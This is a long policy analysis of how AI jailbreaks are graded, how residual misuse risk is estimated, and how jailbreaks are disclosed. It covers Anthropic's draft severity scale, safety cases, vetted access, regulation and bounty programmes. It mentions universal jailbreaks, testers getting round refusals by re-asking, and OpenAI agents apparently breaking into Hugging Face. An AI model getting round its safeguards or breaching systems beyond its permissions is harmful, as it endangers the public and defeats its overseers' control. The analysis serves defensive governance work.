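When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it also outlined a method for grading jailbreaks. It was developing the method with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, the programme through which it gives Mythos models to defenders. In July, it published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Its levels are CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

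Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What assessors judge | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models | Widely available tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or kinds of attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many different targets and tasks |
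| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization involve different kinds of skill. A jailbreak might produce an exploit that impresses professional hackers but take a specialist in language models a week to operate. That jailbreak would score high on capability gain and low on ease. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If a model lists 50 possible flaws and only two are real, picking them out takes the expert judgement that the model was supposed to provide.

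The scoring starts with capability gain. If that is zero, the assessors stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise they add the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level. They can then raise the level if they think the total understates the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic gives three example reasons for raising it. The jailbreak may have produced something very dangerous in itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. The developer may have no quick way to block it. Or the jailbreak may combine with another known weakness to create something worse.

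Adding the scores makes sense if the points work like logarithms. Suppose each point stands for a threefold increase in risk. Three more points would then make a jailbreak 27 times as serious (3 × 3 × 3). But zero points on an axis would multiply the risk by one, leaving it unchanged. Without the separate rule for zero capability gain, a technique that gave attackers nothing new could therefore still get a high total by being broad, easy and well known.

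### How the same behaviour can score high and then zero

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, about a tenth of all digital assets were vulnerable when researchers discovered the flaw in 2021. Attackers could use it to steal data and install ransomware, among other things.

Suppose a jailbreak had led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021. Anthropic assumes for the example that no other tool or model could find the flaw then, so the capability gain is large and the jailbreak gets a serious rating. If a jailbreak led a model to find the same flaw today, the capability gain would be zero and the rating would be CJS-0, because every scanner, including free ones, already detects it.

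The CJS level measures how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, so it has to change as their other tools improve. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry uses to rate flaws from 0 to 10, instead measures how much damage a flaw can do on a computer that still has it. Log4Shell therefore still has a CVSS score of 10, even though a patch has been available since December 2021.

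### Scoring the Amazon report

If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline had a capability gain of zero, at least for the flaws in the report. The assessors would therefore rate it CJS-0 without considering its breadth or ease.

The deciding axis in this case is therefore the one Anthropic had used to defend itself two weeks earlier. That is awkward, but it doesn't make the axis wrong. CNAS, which has no product to protect, proposed a similar axis, called "unlocks", in its four-part test. Amazon, which raised the alarm, is also helping to draft the scale. But unlocks is only one of four considerations in the CNAS test, so a low rating on it doesn't end the assessment.

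The zero rule is safe only if assessors measure what a technique can do, rather than what its discoverers did with it. Researchers who want to report a problem quickly and responsibly may well use known or planted flaws, as Amazon's did. An assessor who looks only at their results would give a zero to a technique that might also uncover unknown flaws in a bank's software. Assessors should try the technique on targets where other tools fail before giving it a zero.

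Discoverability is hard to score in this case. The technique was easy to find, which calls for the highest score. But Amazon, a trusted reporter, had taken it to the government privately, and a technique scores zero under the draft when a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. By 15 June, Kahn had published the wording, so the technique was public. The draft needs to specify which condition takes priority. Scoring an easily found technique as if it were already known would be safer, because attackers can find it without reading a report.

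### A baseline that moves

On cyber tasks, UK AISI has found open-weight models that match closed models released four to seven months earlier. At that pace, a jailbreak of a new model could rate CJS-3 in June and CJS-0 by the following winter, even if nobody had fixed it. The lower rating makes sense for a decision about a single model, because withdrawing it achieves little once the same help is freely available elsewhere.

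But a level may fall because many more people now have the dangerous ability, so a lower level doesn't mean that the public is safer. A government that follows only CJS levels could see every reported jailbreak become less severe while cyberattacks increase. It would need a separate measure of the total threat to notice the increase.

A CJS level therefore needs a date and a list of the tools that assessors used for comparison. Assessors also have to decide whether a competitor's badly guarded model counts as an existing tool. If it does, one company's weak safeguards will lower the severity level given to a jailbreak of another company's model.

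### Developers grading their own models

The rule against lowering a level is meant to stop assessors from explaining away a high total. It offers little protection if they enter low scores from the start, and a zero for capability gain ends the process. A developer grading its own model has a reason to score low, because a high score may bring bad publicity, urgent work or a visit from the government.

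Outside testers say this conflict already affects how companies treat their findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers listen to reports but dispute their severity and decide alone when to update the safeguards. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many leading developers, and he reports uneven treatment even with those connections. Testers also have a reason to overrate their findings, because an important discovery is good for their reputation. This is an argument for having someone other than the developer or the tester assign the level, and for publishing the four scores so that others can challenge them.

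*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, argues that the scale should move to a body such as OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its lists of common software weaknesses. OWASP is already developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which also covers problems such as poisoned training data. The article's author is a founding member of that project and admits to being biased. Other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and the National Security Agency, so moving the scale there would reduce the companies' control while still drawing on their knowledge.

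### Risks the scale misses

The draft covers only cyberattacks, and its method would be hard to apply to biology. An assessor can measure capability gain in hacking by giving several models the same program and comparing the flaws they find, but nobody can safely compare how well models help to make a pathogen. Breadth would also have to be judged differently. A jailbreak that helps with only one software vulnerability usually does limited damage, but a single answer about biology could be enough to cause serious harm if it gave a skilled group the one step it was missing.

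Other scores cover more subjects but have their own problems. The bug-bounty programme 0DIN rates jailbreaks in any field from 0 to 10. Its formula, described in *Jailbreak Evaluation*, gives 40% of the weight to how many vendors and models a technique affects, 30% to how flexibly it works across subjects and 30% to how dangerous the outputs are. A technique that works on only one company's model therefore can't score much above 6, however dangerous that model is. The formula suits a programme meant to warn the whole industry, but it would be a poor guide to whether a particular model should stay online.

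The CNAS test includes "depth", meaning whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or an extended task that the model carries out as an agent. Anthropic's draft has no axis for this. Depth matters a great deal in hacking because real attacks take many steps. Assessors using the draft could partly account for it under breadth or ease of weaponization, but two assessors might do so differently and give the same jailbreak different levels.

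The draft also ignores how the model is deployed. In Resilient Cyber's example, a jailbreak that would be embarrassing in a customer-service chatbot could be disastrous in an agent that can change a company's live systems. A developer can't assess every customer's setup, so customers would have to adjust the rating themselves. Resilient Cyber doubts that most will, because most organisations never made the equivalent adjustment to CVSS scores.

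### What two decades of CVSS suggest

CVSS gave software companies, security teams and regulators a common language, but many organisations then used its scores to decide what to repair first. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than picking them at random, because the scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. The US government's civilian cybersecurity agency has since replaced deadlines based on CVSS scores with a decision procedure.

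A newer system estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days. According to the article's figures, organisations that use it can cover the same amount of risk with an eighth of the repair work. Anthropic's draft partly takes this likelihood into account by including ease of weaponization and discoverability, which both affect how soon attacks are likely. But both are still estimated in advance. Evidence that people are actually using a jailbreak would have to come from monitoring traffic, and the developers hold nearly all of that data.

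A common scale has gained support. On 10 November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). It grades a jailbreak by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. A shared system would make it harder for one company to choose a definition of severity that suits it, but it would not by itself solve the problem of companies grading jailbreaks of their own models.

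### From a rating to a withdrawal

Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. But Anthropic does not name a level at which it would take a model offline. CNAS lists ending public access as one possible response but does not specify how high the risk must be.

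A severity level alone could not determine whether to withdraw a model, because that also depends on what else the developer can do. If Anthropic could block a CJS-3 jailbreak within an hour, taking the model away from hundreds of millions of people would achieve almost nothing. A CJS-2 jailbreak that will take months to fix could be a stronger reason for withdrawal, especially if monitoring shows that attackers are using it and they couldn't get the same help from another model.

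## How much residual risk is acceptable, and who decides?

Whether to release a model, or later withdraw it, depends on its residual risk, the risk of harm that remains with all the safeguards in place. Red-teamers report hours of effort and success rates. People then have to estimate the harm from those results and decide how much is too much.

### From hours of effort to expected harm

A developer can make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition of a safety case from a British military standard and describes two arguments a developer can make about misuse. One is that the model isn't capable enough to help with serious harm. The other is that safeguards stop people from using the capabilities it has. Anthropic's case for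 offering Fable 5 to the public has to rest on the second argument.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote such an argument for an imaginary developer. Some of them work at UK AISI, and the argument builds on the institute's five-step method. Its main claim is that the model adds no more than a set amount of expected harm per year, which the developer can measure in deaths or money.

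Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many answers each person has obtained after each hour of work. When a red-teamer would have been banned, the developer tells them and adds time to their score, based on a separate test of how hard it is to get a new account. It doesn't ban them, because constant bans would make the results erratic.

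An "uplift model" then converts the extra time into risk. It assumes that safeguards help by making an attack take longer, so that more people give up. Let p₀(t) be an attacker's chance of success after t days with an unguarded model, and p₁(t) the chance with the guarded one. If the attacker makes Q requests a day, and getting r answers past the safeguards takes E(r) extra days, then

p₁(r/Q + E(r)) = p₀(r/Q)

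In words, r answers are worth the same to both attackers, but the one facing safeguards gets them E(r) days later.

To use invented numbers, suppose a novice needs 100 answers, requests five a day, and then has a 10% chance of success. Getting the answers takes 20 days with an unguarded model, and 60 if the safeguards add 40 days. If half of all attackers would keep going for 20 days but only a tenth for 60, the share of attempts that succeed falls from 5% to 1%. The developer multiplies that share by the number of attempts per year and the damage from each success, then subtracts the harm that would have happened without the model. If the result is above the limit, the developer doesn't release the model.

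After release, many more people start looking for jailbreaks. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps its red team working, and lets it search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets as an attacker might. When the forecast risk approaches the limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues admit that the month is arbitrary, but they show how to check it with a simulation. When a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated every safeguard, the simulated risk took three months to reach the limit, because attackers needed time to finish their projects.

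That reassurance applies only to slow projects. Clymer and colleagues leave rapid harms as an open problem, and say their argument is difficult to make when a few requests are enough to cause harm. Someone with a jailbroken hacking agent may need only hours. The method therefore suits biological weapons much better than cyberattacks, for which UK AISI keeps finding universal jailbreaks. The example also covers only novices with less than $30,000, so a developer worried about a skilled group or a state would need another argument.

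### A calculation with invented numbers

A simpler calculation, with invented numbers, makes it easier to see which inputs matter most. Suppose 200 people a year try to use a model to cause a disaster, and 30% of them, or 60 people, persist after it refuses. If 2% of those 60 get a working jailbreak, that is 1.2 people a year. If 5% of those with a jailbreak go on to cause a disaster they couldn't have caused otherwise, the expected number of disasters is 0.06 a year, or about one every 17 years.

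Now suppose somebody posts a working jailbreak online, and 30 of the 60 get it. The expected number of disasters rises to 1.5 a year. The risk is 25 times as high, although the model and the attackers' intentions haven't changed.

How much of that risk materialises depends on how long the public jailbreak keeps working.

| Time the public jailbreak works | Expected disasters that year |
|---|---|
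| Never | 0.06 |
| 1 week | 0.09 |
| 30 days | 0.18 |
| 90 days | 0.42 |
| All year | 1.5 |

A developer that fixes a public jailbreak within a week keeps the yearly risk close to its original level, even if it could not have prevented the jailbreak.

In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), on its first model with classifiers against weapons misuse, Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. With the invented numbers, that would mean 0.20 to 0.35 disasters a year, about three-quarters or more of them resulting from jailbreaks on those days. This estimate is too pessimistic for weapons, because Anthropic expects a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and 36 days of access scattered across a year would be much less useful than 36 in a row. For hacking, one day of access might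 be enough.

Anthropic also reported that, in responding to attacks, training a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though deploying it could take days. In one test, it trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half of about 16,000 red-teaming prompts. The success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%, while false positives on a set of biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic warned that more sophisticated attacks could take weeks or months to fix. The new classifier for Fable 5 took 18 days.

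A developer can't fix a jailbreak it doesn't know about, and an attacker who keeps one private could use it for months. Anthropic therefore pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets, and in 2025 it offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. For finders who care mainly about money, a bounty works only if it pays more than a criminal buyer would.

### The inputs nobody can measure well

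Red-teaming provides some evidence for the 2% who find a jailbreak. There is much less evidence for the number of would-be attackers, the share who persist, or the chance that a model's help turns a plot that would have failed into a disaster. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that the weapons risk "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". It asked instead whether its safeguards put significant obstacles in the way of the most likely attacks.

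If each of those three inputs could be three times too high or too low, the combined estimate could be wrong by a factor of 27. With an estimate of 0.06 disasters a year, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.002 to 1.6, so the AI model could pass or fail almost any reasonable limit. Clymer and colleagues call their own version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They think it is still generally better than having no model, and they suggest cautious assumptions, but warn that too much caution would produce false alarms.

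The comparisons in this example are more reliable than the totals, because a public jailbreak multiplies the risk by 25 whether there are 20 attackers or 2,000. The ratio is also rough, since people who download a jailbreak may be less capable than people who find their own, while publicity could attract more attackers. The calculation is good enough to justify paying for fast repair, but not to establish that a model is safe.

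### A limit on total risk

One possible standard is a limit on the harm a model is expected to cause, regardless of what other companies do. Anthropic came close to this in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). It promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its precautions would keep risks "below acceptable levels", but it did not define "acceptable" with a number.

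Other companies haven't done so either, judging by the thresholds collected in the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Those of Amazon, Google DeepMind and Meta contain no probabilities. The forum explains that limits on risk are hard to apply because future risks are hard to estimate, so most companies use capability thresholds. Several of these depend on whether a model gives attackers "significant" or "material" help, and the forum concedes that developers must judge for themselves what those words mean. A capability threshold also defines when a company needs better safeguards, but not how good they have to be.

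A limit on each model's risk doesn't limit the total risk from all models. If the limit were 0.1 disasters a year per model, a model at 0.06 would pass, but ten such models, each with its own attackers, would together cause 0.6 a year.

### No more risk than other models already pose

In February 2026, Anthropic began separating what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It doesn't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if others don't. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, the overall risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

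This standard is only partly relative. Anthropic still promises protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as robust as those it introduced in 2025. It must also publish regular Risk Reports that assess overall risk and marginal risk, the risk its own models add, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. But, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy allows for a model that is dangerous in absolute terms but adds little to the danger from other developers' models.

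The relative standard is right that strengthening one model achieves little if attackers can switch to another, but every company can make that argument. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, both easy to jailbreak, and attackers using them cause 1.5 disasters a year. If only one company fixes its model, the attackers move to the other and the total stays at 1.5, so each company can truthfully say that its own weak safeguards add nothing. The risk falls only if both improve, and a standard that assesses each company separately gives neither a reason to improve first.

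A standard that compares each new model with the last can also loosen over time. If each model is allowed to be 10% more dangerous than the one before it, the danger could be 2.6 times as great after ten releases.

A fixed baseline avoids both problems. In its 2025 report, Anthropic measured added harm against a world in which attackers had only the tools of 2023, so nobody could justify added harm by pointing to a competitor's newer model. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale counts competitors' models as existing tools, which is a reasonable way to decide how urgently to fix a jailbreak but a poor way to decide how much risk the industry may create. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework took a middle position. It let the company relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after a public acknowledgement and if OpenAI's safeguards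 remained more protective than the competitor's.

### Matching the best competitor

An alternative standard would require companies to match the best safeguards in use. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would have failed it in FAR.AI's July tests. Testers can check whether a company meets this standard without estimating how many terrorists there are. Companies also couldn't use the usual excuse that a competitor's safeguards are weaker, because they would have to compare themselves with the competitor whose safeguards are strongest.

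Even the best safeguards may not be good enough. UK AISI often needed only hours to find universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards, which were among the strongest anywhere. The most capable model also needs better protection than any existing model has, so its developer has nobody to copy. For a company whose model can do little harm, matching the leader's safeguards may be wasteful. OpenAI's latest monitoring adds about 20% to its computing, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

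### No known serious jailbreak

The simplest standard, which would let a model stay online as long as nobody knows of a serious jailbreak, would reward companies for not looking for one. A developer that hires no testers and discourages outsiders from reporting problems would pass more easily than one that invites UK AISI to test its safeguards.

It is also a poor guide to the future. GPT-5.6 may have met this standard on launch day, yet UK AISI expected to find more jailbreaks. Under Anthropic's 2025 forecast of a public jailbreak on up to one day in five, a model would fail the standard on as many as 73 days a year. If each discovery led to a withdrawal, the service would repeatedly go offline and come back. It makes more sense for the discovery of a serious jailbreak to start a repair deadline, like the month that Clymer and colleagues give their developer, with withdrawal if the developer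 misses it.

### What attackers use

Attackers can use any model that is good enough for their purpose, even if better ones exist. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency largely blamed the wide availability of automated hacking tools combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets other software use a model. A reseller's customers are hidden behind the reseller's account, so identity checks and bans don't reach them directly, although classifiers can still scan what they send.

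The NCSC said the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Earlier that month, officials had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). So AI is making ordinary attacks faster and cheaper, and much of that would continue even if every leading closed model could not be jailbroken.

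The gap between open-weight and closed models is also narrowing. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months in mid-2026, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. An attempt at a long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek got less far. DeepSeek occasionally refused other tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again. GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

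Open models are already so useful for hacking that Lawfare, a publication on law and security, accepts that "the genie is out of the bottle." That is fair for routine attacks, but not yet for the hardest ones. In the summer of 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* compared a new Chinese model with the strongest American ones, whose outer safeguards the testers had switched off. The models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The most capable models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3 did complete a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

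A jailbreak of a Mythos-level model could therefore still have given attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere, at least that summer. UK AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, by using the strongest closed models to fix their systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards. It also cautions that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jump in ability that closed models made in April 2026.

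Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks, and that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to use them for troubleshooting weapons, designing explosives and planning attacks. Some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. These reports are evidence that dangerous people keep trying after a model refuses, but they don't show how much the models helped.

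Developers' own records suggest that AI can help attackers substantially. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a summary of Anthropic's data by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that AI let some low-skilled attackers work at the level of much more capable ones. But Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and careful attackers may choose an open-weight model to avoid being monitored.

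### Giving the strongest version only to vetted users

If a developer can't tell a defender from a criminal by the text of a request, it can check the person instead. Anthropic does this with Mythos 5. OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak, which it expanded in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*, the Daybreak Blue tier offers general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer cyber safeguards, and the Daybreak Red tier offers models trained for security work.

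OpenAI measured how often each version completed requests for sensitive tasks such as building exploits and getting around login systems. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, while the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the outer safeguards made almost no difference to these requests, presumably because the model's own refusal training still blocked them. Professionals gained access to these capabilities through a model trained to refuse less, and anyone who stole their accounts would gain the same access.

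Capable models also help defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber found two previously unknown flaws in Chrome that attackers could have combined, and Google fixed them. Around 100 security researchers had protested that the restrictions on Fable 5 took the best models away from defenders.

Vetted access lowers the number of people who could misuse a model, but it removes most of the obstacles for anyone who gets in. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5,000 people have vetted access and attackers take over one account in 1,000 each year. Five attackers a year then get the full model without a jailbreak. If 5% of them cause a disaster, the expected number of disasters is 0.25 a year, about four times the 0.06 for the guarded public model. If attackers take over only one account in 10,000, the expected number falls to 0.025. Vetted access is safer only if account security is very good, which explains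 why OpenAI requires identity checks, monitoring, legal declarations and, since September, a physical security key for every individual account.

The programmes are also growing. The Next Web reports that companies including IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike can now build the Daybreak models into their products and services. This brings the tools to defenders who would never apply for access themselves, but it makes OpenAI depend on other companies to control who uses them. Keeping the programme small, however, could exclude hospitals and small software firms, which may need help with security more than the large companies that can easily pass the checks.

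### Who decides now

In most cases the developer decides. It chooses the threshold, tests the model, judges the safeguards and can rewrite the rules. OpenAI has classed Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber ability, which under its Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards. In August, Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting that framework, after its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic sets public safety goals, but GovAI notes that the company calls them "no hard commitments". Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a company has changed its policy in response to new evidence, which is sensible, or because a limit has become inconvenient.

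The European Union goes furthest in making this a legal matter. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and its code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies that sign the code must define what risk they consider acceptable, justify that choice, allow a safety margin, and hold back any model that doesn't meet their criteria. Their safeguards must also be robust to attacks such as jailbreaks. Most leading American developers signed in 2025, though Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can challenge a company's reasoning, but the code sets no numerical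 limit on acceptable risk.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But it sets no threshold for how likely such an incident must be before a developer has to act.

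Two details of that definition matter for jailbreaks. First, it excludes information that people can already find in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for general-purpose AI. A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous answers by pointing out that a competitor's model gives them too. Second, it covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a criminal directs a jailbroken model step by step may fall outside it, although this is one of the main ways people misuse these models.

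In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Anthropic still said in its July 2026 policy that it would meet the requirements of California's SB 53 in separate documents.

The federal government has no general legal standard for residual risk, and its 2026 testing framework is voluntary. Yet it used export controls to take Fable 5 offline without publishing what level of risk would have been acceptable. A developer can therefore follow its own framework, comply with California law and still have its model suddenly taken offline.

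Anthropic argues that companies shouldn't have the final word. Its policy recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must make a case for their models' safety and whether each case is good enough, ideally under national laws that use similar standards of evidence. Until then, it suggests voluntary reviews by independent auditors. Either arrangement would give some say to people who bear the risk but don't profit from the model. An outside body would still have to choose a limit on risk, with no better data on the number of attackers than the companies have.

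## How should jailbreaks and residual risk be disclosed?

No matter who sets the limit on residual risk, outsiders can check whether a model meets it only if they know what attackers can still do. This requires people who find jailbreaks to report them to the developer, and the developer or a government to then tell the public what risk remains.

### How software companies handle reported flaws

Software security has a long-standing routine for disclosing flaws, called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company that makes the software. The company writes a patch, and the researcher publishes the details once the patch is out or an agreed deadline has passed. Anthropic follows this routine when it finds flaws in other people's software. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* sets a target of sharing details after 30 days for critical and high-severity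 flaws and 45 days for others, or after a patch is released.

Users learn from publication why they should install the patch, and the deadline gives a slow company a reason to hurry. When a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can inform all of them and arrange a common publication date. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988.

This routine works poorly for jailbreaks. Developers have a hard time telling whether they have fixed one, because close variants may still work. If they do, publishing the original technique gives attackers a good starting point. Users also have less need for the details, because the developer updates the model on its own servers and they have nothing to install.

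One jailbreak may work on models from several companies. If the person who finds it tells only one company and publishes once that company has fixed it, the others are left exposed. Telling all of them takes a lot of work. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms.

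The evidence that a jailbreak works can also be dangerous, because a researcher has to show what the model produced, which may include instructions for a weapon. A report on a software flaw may contain an exploit, but the exploit stops working on patched computers, whereas instructions for making a toxin are just as useful after the developer fixes the model.

In *From bugs to bypasses*, published in September 2025, UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre considered how far the disclosure process for software vulnerabilities could be adapted to AI safeguards. They broadly welcomed programmes that invite the public to report jailbreaks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Such programmes can keep safeguards up to date after release and give researchers a legitimate way to practise their skills. The agencies recommended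 a clearly defined scope, so that participants know what counts as success, and reports that staff can easily track and reproduce. They also wanted developers to deal with known weaknesses before inviting the public to look for more.

The agencies warned that sorting the reports could take a lot of work. Rowe explains in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that a company without mature security management might mishandle them. The agencies left several questions open, including how to handle attacks that work on many models and how public the programmes should be.

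### Which companies accept reports

In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) either had no disclosure programme or had one that left out jailbreaks and dealt with ordinary security flaws, such as ways to get into another user's account.

xAI's bounty programme refers problems with its models to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. xAI may have read the report and acted on it without telling him, and one email is little evidence of how the company treats reports in general. But he had no way of knowing whether the jailbreak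 still worked, and so whether it was safe to discuss.

Google's AI bounty programme pays up to $20,000 but excludes jailbreaks, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google doesn't think a bounty programme is the right way to deal with jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It encourages people to use the reporting tools inside its products instead.

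Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those tools. Users can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe", but they get no acknowledgement. They can also report unlawful content through a form, but according to the form, Google may take no action. Both tools are for complaints about a particular answer and have no place to describe a technique that produces hundreds of such answers.

Google is partly right about repairs. UK AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 after OpenAI had dealt with the earlier ones, so fixing reported cases doesn't remove the underlying weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Google's argument may justify not paying for reports, but the company would still benefit from knowing about a jailbreak that unlocks weapons advice, even if every repair took years. The argument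 therefore doesn't justify having no monitored channel for serious reports.

Fear of lawsuits may also discourage companies from accepting reports. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's dangers could help plaintiffs prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may ignore reports for this reason, though they have no direct evidence that any company has.

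Researchers have legal worries of their own, because getting a model to produce harmful answers breaks the developer's usage policy. Anthropic promises in its general bug bounty policy of May 2026 not to take legal action against people who research security flaws in good faith. Jailbreaks are outside the policy's scope, though it includes an email address for reporting them. Researchers outside Anthropic's specialised programmes can therefore report jailbreaks, but they can't be sure the legal promise covers them.

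### What confidentiality agreements forbid

Anthropic runs a separate bounty for biology, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Accepted applicants get free access to a version of the latest model with its current classifiers. Anthropic decides how much to pay using an internal scoring guide.

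Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may tell people that the programme exists and that they are taking part, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one the company has already resolved. OpenAI's biology bounty has a similar rule, covering "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that these agreements have no end date. It is also unclear whether a participant may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. The jailbreaks that work on the most models could therefore be disclosed to only one company. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5, asks why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it.

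Some capable people may refuse to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, one commenter on the technology forum Hacker News said the subject was in their area of interest but that an NDA was "a lot to ask". Others publish their jailbreaks on social media instead, which gives the developer no time to prepare.

Companies have good reasons for some secrecy. A list of test questions shows which facts the developer considers most dangerous, and details of a classifier help people evade it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept much of this reasoning and would let NDAs cover harmful outputs and complete prompts. They want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed, and to inform governments and other affected developers.

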